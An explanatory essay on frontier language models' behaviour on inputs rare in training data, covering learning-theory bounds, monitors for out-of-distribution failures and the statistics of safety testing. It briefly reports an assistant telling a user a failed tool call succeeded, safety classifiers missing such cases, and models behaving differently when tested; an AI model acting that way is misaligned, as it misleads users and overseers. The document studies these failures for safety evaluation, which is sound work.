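# How frontier language models behave on inputs rare in their training data, and what this means for safety guarantees

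## Training data, rare inputs and the kinds of safety guarantee

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process to produce answers, computer code or commands to other software. Developers fit the program to very large collections of text, which contain many examples of some kinds of input, such as English news and Python code, and hardly any of others. The model produces output for all of them, because it can compute next-token probabilities for any string of tokens. Whether anyone can guarantee in advance that its answers to rare inputs will be safe depends on the data as much as on the model.

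A distribution over inputs gives each possible input's probability of occurring. The training distribution gives these probabilities for a model's training data, and the deployment distribution gives them for what people and programs send to the model in use. Nobody can write down either distribution in full, and users' habits change from month to month. An input is out-of-distribution if it occurs rarely or never under the training distribution, and in-distribution otherwise. A sparse region is a set of similar inputs with few or no examples in the training data. Coverage is how much of the deployment distribution the training data, or a set of test questions, represents. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained or tested on and the deployment distribution.

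A failure is an output that breaks a stated safety requirement, as judged by a stated rule. A failure rate is the probability of a failure on an input drawn from a named distribution. The rate means little without the distribution, because the same model may fail on one in a million ordinary messages but on every message that contains some odd phrase.

### Pretraining text and safety examples

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in web pages, papers and code, and picks up most of its knowledge. Post-training then turns it into an assistant and teaches it most of its safety behaviour, such as refusing to help build a weapon. Post-training usually combines fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely.

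The two stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the individual datasets used to train a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning version was then trained on about 2.27 million example answers, of which roughly 90,000, or 4%, came from the three datasets listed under safety. For the version that answers without written-out reasoning, about 110,000 of 2.15 million examples came from safety datasets. Reinforcement learning for the reasoning version used about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety domain.

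*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of its pretraining text. It reports a wider gap for another open model, with 37.5 billion tokens of post-training against 8 trillion of pretraining. If safety data made up 4% of Olmo 3's post-training tokens, as it does of the examples, there would be one token of safety training for about every 3,300 of pretraining. The true share is probably smaller, because refusals tend to be shorter than worked mathematics. How far this ratio applies to the largest commercial models is a guess, since their developers seldom publish such a breakdown.

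An input can therefore be familiar to the model's knowledge and unfamiliar to its safety training. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, built a set of tests around this possibility. They trained safety classifiers, models that read a conversation and flag it if it looks unsafe, on about 85,000 labelled conversations from which they had deliberately left out certain known kinds of misbehaviour. In one omitted kind, the assistant calls a piece of software, the call fails or the tool does not exist, and the assistant tells the user that all went well. A classifier built on a 9-billion-parameter model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kinds it had trained on and 0.6% of these. The underlying model had surely met plenty of error messages in pretraining. What it lacked was any example that marked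 this use of them as unsafe. (The experiment concerns a classifier, so it bears only indirectly on how the answering model itself would behave.)

Pretraining can also affect how safely a model behaves after post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares 6.9-billion-parameter models pretrained on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. On multiple-choice scenarios, the ordinary pretrained model favoured the misaligned option about 45% of the time, against 9% for a model whose pretraining included many synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, the gap narrowed to 35% against 13%. The documents resembled the test questions, which may explain much of the effect. Still, counting only the safety examples in post-training understates what a model has learned about how an AI should act.

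### Three ways of being rare

The most obvious rare input is a topic or language that seldom appears in the training data. A rare language can expose a safety gap, but rarity alone does not determine whether a model answers unsafely. Open safety data is mostly English, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested models on harmful requests in 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B gave unsafe answers to none of the English originals but to 13.7% of the translations. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of unsafe answers fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation, and Qwen3.5 27B's stayed under 1% throughout.

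Other inputs are rare because they combine familiar parts in a new way. Suppose, for illustration, that requests vary only in topic, language and format, and that there are 10,000 topics, 100 languages and 100 formats, which makes 100 million combinations. Ninety thousand safety examples, spread evenly, would include each language and each format 900 times but cover fewer than one combination in a thousand. Adding more data helps little, because the number of combinations grows faster than anyone can write examples. Safety then depends on whether the model combines what it learned about the parts.

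A situation can also be new, so that each sentence may look ordinary but the task does not resemble anything in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts this as distribution shift, which for language models can include changes in the interaction protocol, the tools and the goals as well as the inputs. The main case is a long task with tools. By step 200, the model is reading mostly its own earlier output and tool results, so one unusual step can lead to a state that no training example contains.

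Training data for such tasks exists but is limited. The Olmo 3 mix has about 228,000 tool-use examples. About 200,000 of them use a simulated environment, and fewer than a quarter of those involve more than one exchange with the environment per request. Ettinger and colleagues list the tool-use examples separately from the safety sets, so presumably few examples show something dangerous coming up halfway through a long tool task.

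These categories overlap. A request in Yoruba in the middle of a week-long software job is rare in all three ways, and if the model failed, it would be hard to tell which of them was the cause.

### Why distance from the data is hard to define

Describing training data as thin around an input assumes some notion of which inputs are close to one another, and there is no agreed notion for text. Similar wording is not a reliable guide, because two nearly identical strings can call for opposite responses. Neuwinger and colleagues, for example, made harmless counterparts to their harmful prompts by filling the same sentence template with different words. Conversely, a translated prompt makes the same request in different words.

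Feng and colleagues instead measured distance inside the model. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's internal activations lie from a normal distribution fitted to the activations of safe training conversations. Adding this measure to the safety classifier helped to catch unfamiliar misbehaviour, but the combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of a set of harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. Combining the classifier with a detector based on perplexity, roughly how improbable a model finds the tokens on average, flagged 10.9% of the same conversations. With twenty Swahili examples, the Mahalanobis monitor's rate fell from 98.4% to 7.6%. Because the results change so much with the choice of measure and with twenty examples, this kind of distance is useful as an alarm but a poor basis for a definition.

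*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that the boundary between in- and out-of-distribution inputs has become blurry for models trained on web-scale text, because nearly every input resembles something in the data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using a toy model trained from scratch, letter by letter, on simple synthetic stories that should contain no typing errors, so that a typo is reliably new to the model. The paper reports that both typos and jailbreak prompts (inputs designed to defeat safety training) activate extra, spurious internal features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable. Researchers can be this sure that an input is new only when they know the training data completely.

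The textbook distinction is between interpolation, which is predicting at points among the training examples, and extrapolation, which is predicting at points beyond them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the standard geometric definition, under which predicting at a new point counts as interpolation if the point lies in the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In one dimension, the hull is the interval between the lowest and highest examples.

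In many dimensions, the hull of a finite sample contains almost no new points, because most of the volume lies near the boundary. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the same explanation. In 100 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by a tenth leaves about 0.003% of its volume, so new points almost always land in the outer shell, which the hull does not reach. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a theorem that Balestriero and colleagues cite puts the number of examples needed for the hull to be likely to contain a new point at about 2^(d/2)/d when d is large. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion. For d = 4,096, an ordinary width for the internal vectors of a mid-sized language model, the number has more than 600 digits.

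Even if the data varies in only a few ways, such as along a single curved line, an exponentially large sample is needed for new points to fall inside its convex hull when that line bends through many dimensions. The same problem appears in a trained network's internal representation. Balestriero and colleagues took the representation of an image network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and picked dimensions from it at random. With 10 dimensions, 90% of new ImageNet photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs; with 30, about 1% did. Such networks still classify new photographs well, so being outside the hull cannot by itself predict failure. A follow-up on image classifiers, *Over-parameterization* (2022), agrees that they extrapolate but describes the extent as "significant yet limited", which suggests that how far and in which direction an input lies outside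 the hull matter more than whether it lies outside.

These results concern images and idealised points. Text may differ in detail, but extrapolation is probably the norm there too. Many rules can fit the same training data and still give different outputs on other inputs. Which rule a model follows depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some rules over others that fit equally well.

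The phrase "distributional generalization" also has a narrower technical sense. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained a classifier to label small pictures as animals or objects, after deliberately mislabelling 30% of the cats as objects. They trained it until it reproduced every training label. On new pictures, it labelled roughly 30% of cats as objects, and its labels for other animals were largely unaffected. Ordinary generalisation requires only that the average error be about the same on training and test data. Distributional generalization requires the averages of a family of functions of input and output to match, including the fraction of cats labelled as objects. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, later proved that a property of this type follows from differentially private training, which limits the influence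 of any single example.

Both results compare the training examples with fresh draws from the same distribution. By analogy, if a labelling mistake is confined to one small group of safety examples, a model might repeat it on inputs from that same group. From here on, we use the phrase in its broader sense, to mean how behaviour learned under one distribution carries over to a different one.

### Four kinds of guarantee

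A behavioural guarantee is a claim that, under stated conditions, failures will not occur or will stay below a stated rate. The most common kind puts an upper limit, ε, on the average probability of failure over inputs drawn from a named distribution D. Tests can support such a claim, but the number of test inputs limits how strong it can be.

A system with more traffic needs a smaller ε. ChatGPT handled some 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. One failure per million messages would then mean 2,500 failures a day and more than 900,000 a year, yet a test of 10,000 messages would most likely find no failures. The risk also adds up over long tasks. If each of a task's 1,000 steps has an independent one-in-a-million risk of failure, about one such task in a thousand will contain a failure.

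An average failure rate can also hide failures that are concentrated in one kind of input. If a model fails on one in a million requests overall, but all the failures occur in a language that makes up 0.1% of traffic, it fails on one in a thousand requests in that language. A rate measured in tests also applies in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Its behaviour can differ because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested.

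Because a model samples its answers, the same input may produce a failure on some tries and not on others. The chance that it does is the input's elicitation probability. A worst-input guarantee avoids averaging over inputs because it requires this probability to be below ε for every input in a stated set, however rare or contrived. It is the natural guarantee to ask for when someone is searching for an input that breaks the system. Checking it by trying every input is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different inputs of just 20 tokens.

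A bound that holds under a stated shift lies between these. It covers D and every distribution within some distance of D. One simple version measures that distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of inputs. If the failure rate on D is at most ε and the new distribution is within ρ of D, the new failure rate is at most ε + ρ. If ε is one in a million and ρ is 1%, the bound rises to about one in a hundred, because the model could fail on all of the 1% of traffic that changed.

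Better bounds need assumptions about the function being learned. *Into the danger zone* (2026), on approximating functions of very many variables, proves error bounds for any test distribution within a stated region, which can extend beyond the training data. The bounds hold only if the function belongs to a class fixed in advance. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a function giving a safe reply to each message belongs to such a class.

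The remaining kind of guarantee restricts what the whole system can output, whatever the model computes. If an airline's assistant can send customers only one of forty approved messages, no input, however unusual, will make it send a recipe for a poison. This guarantee holds as long as the surrounding software works and nobody finds a way around it, so it does not require a theory of how the model extrapolates. But it covers only harms that someone can specify as forbidden outputs or actions, and an assistant that must answer medical questions in free text cannot be limited to forty messages.

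## What learning theory promises away from the training data

Learning theory can say a good deal about new inputs as long as they come from the same source as the training data. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model does on fresh draws from the training distribution than on the training examples themselves. In the simplest version, a learner picks one rule from a list of M rules that somebody fixed before seeing any data. If the N training examples are independent draws, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule on the list satisfies

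true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2N).

The bound grows with ln M because a longer list is more likely to contain a bad rule that fits the sample by luck. For a large network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the list contains 2^(16 billion) possible models. Even with a billion independent documents, the added term is about 2.4. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, this bound rules nothing out, and researchers call it vacuous. If someone can compress the same model into 10 million bits, using a coding scheme chosen in advance, the added term drops to about 0.06 and the bound is no longer vacuous.

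Much of the recent progress on non-vacuous bounds has come from compression. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces this progress from Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 bound for a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits to the bounds that Lotfi and colleagues published in 2024 for language models as large as Llama 2. The Llama 2 bound applies to a version with its weights rounded to 2 bits, and may not hold for the original. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) keep the weights unchanged and count the internal features the model uses. They get non-vacuous bounds for two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, from about 50,000 evaluation sequences. They concede that ordinary test statistics on the finished model would give a tighter bound, but their aim is to explain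 why the model generalises. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), two of the three quantities in its bound shrink as models grow: the variance of the loss from token to token and the performance lost by rounding the weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends this line of work to post-training.

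Following Lotfi and colleagues, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that their bound requires the text sequences to be independent draws from one distribution. They bound the average next-token loss, which is very different from a failure rate. Even a bound on the failure rate would only limit an average, so the model could still fail every time in a sparse region of inputs.

### When the inputs come from somewhere else

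In 2010 Ben-David and colleagues published what is probably the best-known bound for two different distributions. Write e_train(h) and e_use(h) for the error rates of a rule h on the training and deployment distributions. For every h in the class of rules that the learner can choose from,

e_use(h) ≤ e_train(h) + d + λ.

The middle term, d, measures how well the rules in the class can tell the two distributions apart. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) defines it as the largest difference, over all pairs of rules, between how often the two rules disagree under one distribution and how often they disagree under the other. Other versions, such as the one in *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), define d as twice this difference and use ½d in the bound. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the two distributions that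 any single rule in the class achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. In use, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong. The rate at which they disagree is at most d higher in use than under the training distribution, where they disagree only if at least one of them errs. Adding these up gives the bound. If a content filter has a 0.1% error rate on its training distribution, d is 5% and λ is 0.2%, the filter would err on at most 5.3% of messages in use.

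Nobody can supply such numbers for a frontier model. Even the first term, which looks easiest, is hard to measure because pretraining text contains no safe and unsafe answers to score, and developers of the largest commercial models seldom publish their post-training prompts. The second term, d, is much harder to measure. It is a maximum over all pairs of rules in the class, which *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* notes is hard to estimate, and it depends on the unknown deployment distribution. It also grows with the flexibility of the class. A class that can represent almost any rule contains two rules that agree on all the training data and disagree on everything new, so d approaches the total variation distance between the distributions. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, conclude that d is almost never small enough for this bound to help in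 cases of practical interest.

The joint error λ is zero if the correct answers are the same under both distributions and the class contains the correct rule. But suppose a question about lethal doses should be answered on a hospital's system and refused in a homework app. A rule that takes only the question as input must get one of them wrong, however much data it is trained on. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David and colleagues' warning that when the joint error is large, there is no hope of finding a good rule by training on the old distribution alone. The survey adds that estimating λ usually requires some labelled data from the new distribution. For a large language model that can read the surrounding context, λ is presumably small, because people can mostly say what a safe reply would be and a big enough model could presumably imitate them. This is a guess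 that the model class contains a good rule, and training may still have found a different one.

The bound has been useful for designing training methods. Methods of the kind that *UDALM* (2021) discusses train a network's internal features so that the old and new domains look alike, which lowers d while the training error stays low. But they need a sample from the new domain, so they cannot prepare a model for inputs that nobody foresaw.

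### Giving rare examples more weight

Sometimes the deployment distribution contains the same kinds of input as the training distribution in different proportions. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying the loss on each training example by the example's probability in deployment divided by its probability in training. The weighted average loss over the training distribution then equals the unweighted average loss over the deployment distribution, provided that every input that can occur in deployment has some chance of occurring in training.

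Reweighted estimates quickly become unreliable in sparse regions. If a region has a training probability of 1 in 10,000 but makes up 1% of use, a sample of 10,000 examples from the training distribution will contain one example from it on average, and that example must carry a weight of 100. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains none, in which case the estimate leaves out 1% of use with no sign that anything is missing. If the sample contains one, the region adds one percentage point to the estimated failure rate when the model fails on that example, and nothing when it succeeds.

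Suppose the model fails on a tenth of the region, so that the region's true contribution is 0.1 percentage points. The weighted estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.32 points, three times the true value. A plain sample of 10,000 inputs from actual use would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. The weighted sample would need a million examples to be as precise.

Aaronson and colleagues prove a learning theorem with the same data requirement. Their weight ratio is roughly the smallest value, over all sets of inputs that matter in use, of training probability divided by probability in use. In the example it is at most 1 in 100. The number of training examples needed to guarantee a given error rate in use is roughly inversely proportional to the ratio, so a ratio of 1 in 100 requires roughly 100 times as much data. When the ratio is zero, the theorem gives no guarantee. They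 say this covers most of the interesting cases, in which the distribution in use includes inputs that the training distribution never produces.

Using the weights in training instead of testing raises another problem. A large network can often fit every training example almost perfectly, so its loss on the one rare example is close to zero. Multiplying that loss by a hundred still leaves it very small, so the weight hardly changes which rule the network learns. In either case, developers also need to know the weights, which would take good estimates of two distributions over text.

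### Rules that agree on all the data

When the training data contains no examples of some kind of input, a learner's predictions on such inputs depend entirely on its inductive bias. Aaronson and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. Two rules fit this data. One is to name the animal, and the other is to name the animal if the pixel is red and the opposite animal otherwise. A network can represent both rules about equally easily. They agree on every training photograph and on every test photograph from the same source, but they disagree on every photograph whose top-left pixel is yellow.

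Classical generalisation bounds do not exclude the second rule, although nobody expects a real network to learn it. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not exclude it either. The two rules agree on every old photograph and disagree on every new one, so d takes its maximum value of 1, even though only one pixel has changed.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different rules that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Suppose an input consists of ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible inputs, and the training data contains 1,000 of them, each correctly labelled safe or unsafe. Nearly 17 million rules fit all the labels, one for each way of labelling the remaining 24 inputs. For any one of those 24, exactly half of the rules give the label "safe". The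 data alone therefore gives no reason to prefer either label, although it covers 98% of the possible inputs.

Safety training data can fit more than one rule. If every harmful request in the post-training data is in English, "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in English" fit equally well. Adding more English examples to the training data or the test won't distinguish the two rules. Adding harmful requests in a few other languages would, but someone has to think of the difference first.

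A learner that prefers simpler rules will favor "refuse harmful requests" only if that rule is simpler in terms of the features the learner starts with. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1940s why simplicity depends on this starting point. In the version that Aaronson and colleagues give, an object is "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030 and blue thereafter, and "bleen" if it is blue until then and green thereafter. Every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. Green seems the simpler idea, but a speaker whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter". A language model's starting features come from its architecture, training algorithm and pretraining, and no one has a theory that predicts from these which rules the model will prefer.

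### When the relevant features keep their distribution

Aaronson and colleagues give a condition that guarantees transfer. They take the features as given and call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n features. In the grue example, the features are the time and whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire. "Emeralds are green" depends only on the type of stone, while "emeralds are grue" also depends on the time, so a learner restricted to 1-sparse rules cannot choose grue.

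Their main theorem concerns a true rule f that is k-sparse and any k-sparse rule h that fits all the training examples. Let A be the set of features that f or h depends on, which has at most 2k members. Given enough training examples, it is very likely that every such h has an error rate of at most ε on the training distribution and on every distribution under which the features in A keep their joint distribution. The remaining features may change in any way. The number of examples required grows roughly as (v + k log n)/ε, where v measures how flexible the rules are for a fixed choice of k features and n is the total number of features. Because n enters only through its logarithm, learning a rule that uses five features out of a million takes at most about twice as many examples as learning one that uses five out of a thousand.

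The guarantee holds because whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A. If these features keep their distribution, the probability of a disagreement stays the same. The other features can change in any way, so the guarantee can hold even when two distributions have no inputs in common, as with the red and yellow pixels.

The theorem's weakness is that A includes the features of the learned rule as well as those of the true one. If a network learned to name the animal, the pixel is outside A and can change freely, but if it learned the perverse rule, the pixel is in A, the condition fails, and the theorem rightly gives no guarantee. Aaronson and colleagues prove versions with looser conditions. If the features in A only overlap between the two distributions, with weight ratio r, the data requirement rises by a factor of about 1/r, as with importance weighting, except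 that r depends only on the features in A. If no rule fits perfectly, the bound again includes the joint error λ, also divided by r.

The paper also reports an experiment in which simple income classifiers were trained on 2024 census data from California and tested on Texas, using different numbers of the 711 available input columns. With about 100 columns, accuracy was 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700, it was 87.6% and 77.3%. Because the extra columns barely changed accuracy in California, no test there would have revealed the ten-point gap between the states. As the paper acknowledges, this comparison shows only an association, because the differences between the states were checked one column at a time, while the theorem concerns the columns' joint distribution. The classifiers are also logistic regressions, which are much simpler than language models,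 so stronger evidence about language models has to come from experiments on networks with known training data.

To apply the theorem to a language model's refusals, someone would first have to specify the features. Individual words won't work, because a request can keep its meaning while all its words change. The model's internal activations are more promising, and for this case Aaronson and colleagues replace a few features with a few directions in a space of n dimensions. The leading term in the data requirement then rises from k × log n to about k × n, where k is the number of features or directions. For ten directions in a 4,096-dimensional activation space, that means roughly 41,000 instead of 83. The rules must also have a limited form, because for some classes of rules the data requirement becomes infinite.

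Next, someone would have to find every direction that affects the model's decision to refuse, which may be the hardest part. A feature that never varied in the training data, like the red pixel, has no visible influence there, so someone would again have to think of it first and then vary it deliberately. Unusual inputs do seem to disturb internal features, as in the toy model of *At the Edge of Understanding*. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal report that the number of active features rises sharply when a model reads random noise. Someone would still have to determine, model by model, whether such features influence refusals.

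Finally, the relevant features must have the same joint distribution in deployment as in training. The guarantee therefore does not cover new combinations of familiar features when more than one of them matters. For example, if a model's refusals depend on both topic and language, a known topic in a known language is not covered if the two never occurred together in training. The guarantee also excludes most attacks, because attackers look for the features that refusals depend on and change them. The theorem seems most useful for ordinary drift, such as new slang, new product names or a different mix of writing styles, where there is some reason to think that the changes do not affect safety.

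### Facts that the data contains once

Theory gives a lower limit on errors for one kind of rare input. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) studies facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. Knowing every other birthday does not help with the next one, so no inductive bias can make up for a missing example. The result concerns hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, and it builds on a method for estimating how much is missing from a dataset.

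Suppose a dataset consists of N independent draws, and that fact i has probability p_i of being the one drawn. The missing mass is the total probability of all the facts that never came up. Fact i stays absent with probability (1 − p_i)^N, so the expected missing mass is

Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^N.

Fact i comes up exactly once with probability N p_i (1 − p_i)^(N−1). Summing over the facts and dividing by N gives the expected number of facts seen once, as a share of all draws:

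Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(N−1).

The two sums differ by a single factor of (1 − p_i), and the gap between them never exceeds 1/N. The share of draws that occur exactly once therefore estimates the probability that the next draw will be new. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and which I. J. Good published in 1953. Intuitively, if we remove one example from the dataset, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when it occurred once, so the share of examples whose fact occurs once measures how often an example contains a fact that the others lack.

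If three of ten statements are about Ada, two about Ben, two about Cy, and one each about Dee, Eli and Fay, the estimate is that 30% of further statements will be about somebody new. This estimate is very rough with only ten statements. With a million, it is within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth with 99% probability, according to a bound that Kalai and colleagues take from earlier work.

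A base model, meaning a model after pretraining only, has to produce some output when a prompt asks for a birthday that wasn't in its training data. The model depends only on the training examples, so if a person appears in none of them, the proof can treat that person's birthday as drawn at random after training. Any date the model gives then has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If the model gives dates for unseen people about as often as the training text would, nearly all the missing mass turns into errors.

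Kalai and colleagues make this precise by turning the model into a classifier. They ask which statements are valid, in an even mixture of true statements and random false ones, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold of one divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice this classifier's error rate. On unseen birthdays the classifier is guessing and gets half of its cases wrong, so twice its error rate is at least about the missing mass. Write s for the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N. With probability of at least 99%,

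error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 for birthdays. In this formula δ measures miscalibration: the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the answers above the threshold and the probability that the training distribution gives to the same answers.

Suppose a model trains on 100 million examples about birthdays, of which 20 million concern people who appear in no other example. Then s is 20%, and subtracting the second term (0.5%) and the third (1.5%) shows that a perfectly calibrated base model gives a false birthday at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner that memorises everything it has seen and guesses otherwise. Its error rate in this example is at most about 20.1%, so there is little room to improve the bound. The correction terms are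 larger for smaller datasets, so with a million examples and the same s, the lower limit falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 it disappears.

The errors fall on people missing from the training data. The people who appear once only indicate how many others are missing, and the model may have memorised their birthdays. s is a share of training examples, not of people. If the other 80 million examples are all about 2 million celebrities, then 91% of the people in the data appear once, but s is still 20%. The error rate also weights each question by its frequency in the training distribution, so if users ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them, the model will be wrong more often than s suggests.

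Abstention affects the bound through both s and δ. Training examples in which the answer is "I don't know" count towards N but not towards the facts seen once, so a corpus with many of them has a lower s. The effect through δ is larger. A model that answers correctly about everyone whose birthday appears in its training data and says "I don't know" about everyone else makes no errors. But it abstains on people for whom the training text would have given a date, so it is miscalibrated by about the missing mass, and δ cancels s. The theorem therefore allows a language model that never states a false birthday, though such a model cannot also be a calibrated imitation of its training text.

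Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the answers above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would reduce its loss, and training would tend to find that improvement. Post-training has no such tendency. Published plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. The bound therefore no longer applies to finished assistants, and whether they guess depends on what post-training rewarded. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, argues that most benchmarks still reward guessing because they score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. If a test instead gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts three for an error, a model scores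 best by answering only when it is more than 75% sure.

The bound also does not apply if the model can look up the answer, or if the fact is not arbitrary. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala had already distinguished arbitrary facts from those that follow from a rule, which a model may get right even in cases it never saw. Most safety judgements look more like the second kind. Whether a request is dangerous usually follows from what it asks for, so a model can in principle judge a new request correctly, and the theorem sets no minimum failure rate for refusals. The load limit of a particular lift can matter just as much for safety, but there is no pattern to learn, and a base model that never saw the figure will tend to supply one about as often as its training text would have.

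## What a finite safety test can certify

Learning theory gives no usable limit on how often a finished assistant will answer unsafely, so developers measure the rate by testing. They send the model a set of prompts, have people or another model judge the answers, and count the failures. If they find none, the true failure rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation gives the highest plausible rate.

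### The rule of three

Suppose testers draw n inputs independently from a distribution, and the model fails on each with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. To get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, we look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

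The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996, or about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983, in an article on interpreting clinical trials in which nothing went wrong.

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.6%, or one in 174. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million independent trials without a failure. One failure in n trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. If the developer then retrains the model to remove the failures, testers strictly speaking have to start the count again, because the earlier trials were run on a different model.

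The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test of this size would have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model's rate is below the bound, because that probability would also depend on what we believed about the rate before the test.

The bound also assumes the judge is right. If the judge misses a fifth of all failures, a run with no flagged failures bounds only the rate of failures the judge would catch, and the bound on the true rate rises to about 3.7/n. At very low failure rates, false alarms are the bigger problem. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand would produce 3,000 false alarms in 3 million trials, and someone would have to check each one.

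### How far a clean result should move an opinion

An upper bound doesn't show how much a clean test should raise a developer's confidence. Kaur (2026) calculates the increase with elementary probability in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The paper is a single-author preprint, but readers can check most of its mathematics with a calculator.

Kaur compares two hypotheses about the failure rate. Under "elevated risk" the rate is p_u. Under "acceptable risk" it is lower, at p_s = r × p_u. Most of the examples set r to 0.5, because a halving is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk:

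Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of elevated risk after the test are the odds before it multiplied by Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 reduces them to a tenth of their earlier value.

Passing all 520 prompts in a safety test is weak evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%, because a model with either rate would probably pass them all. A model with the higher rate would do so 59% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77, so someone who began at even odds should now put the chance of the higher rate at about 44%.

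Turning the formula round gives the number of prompts needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (p_u(1 − r)).

For r = 0.5, Kaur tabulates the number of clean, independent prompts needed to cut the odds of elevated risk by a given factor.

| Failure rate under elevated risk | Twofold | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
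| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The threshold should depend on what is at stake. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and O is the prior odds that the model is unsafe, the expected losses balance when the likelihood ratio is 1/(L × O). For L = 100 and even odds, the test must lower the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of a hundred. The number of prompts, n, grows only with the logarithm of L, so raising L from a hundred to a million triples n, whereas making the failure a hundred times rarer multiplies n by a hundred.

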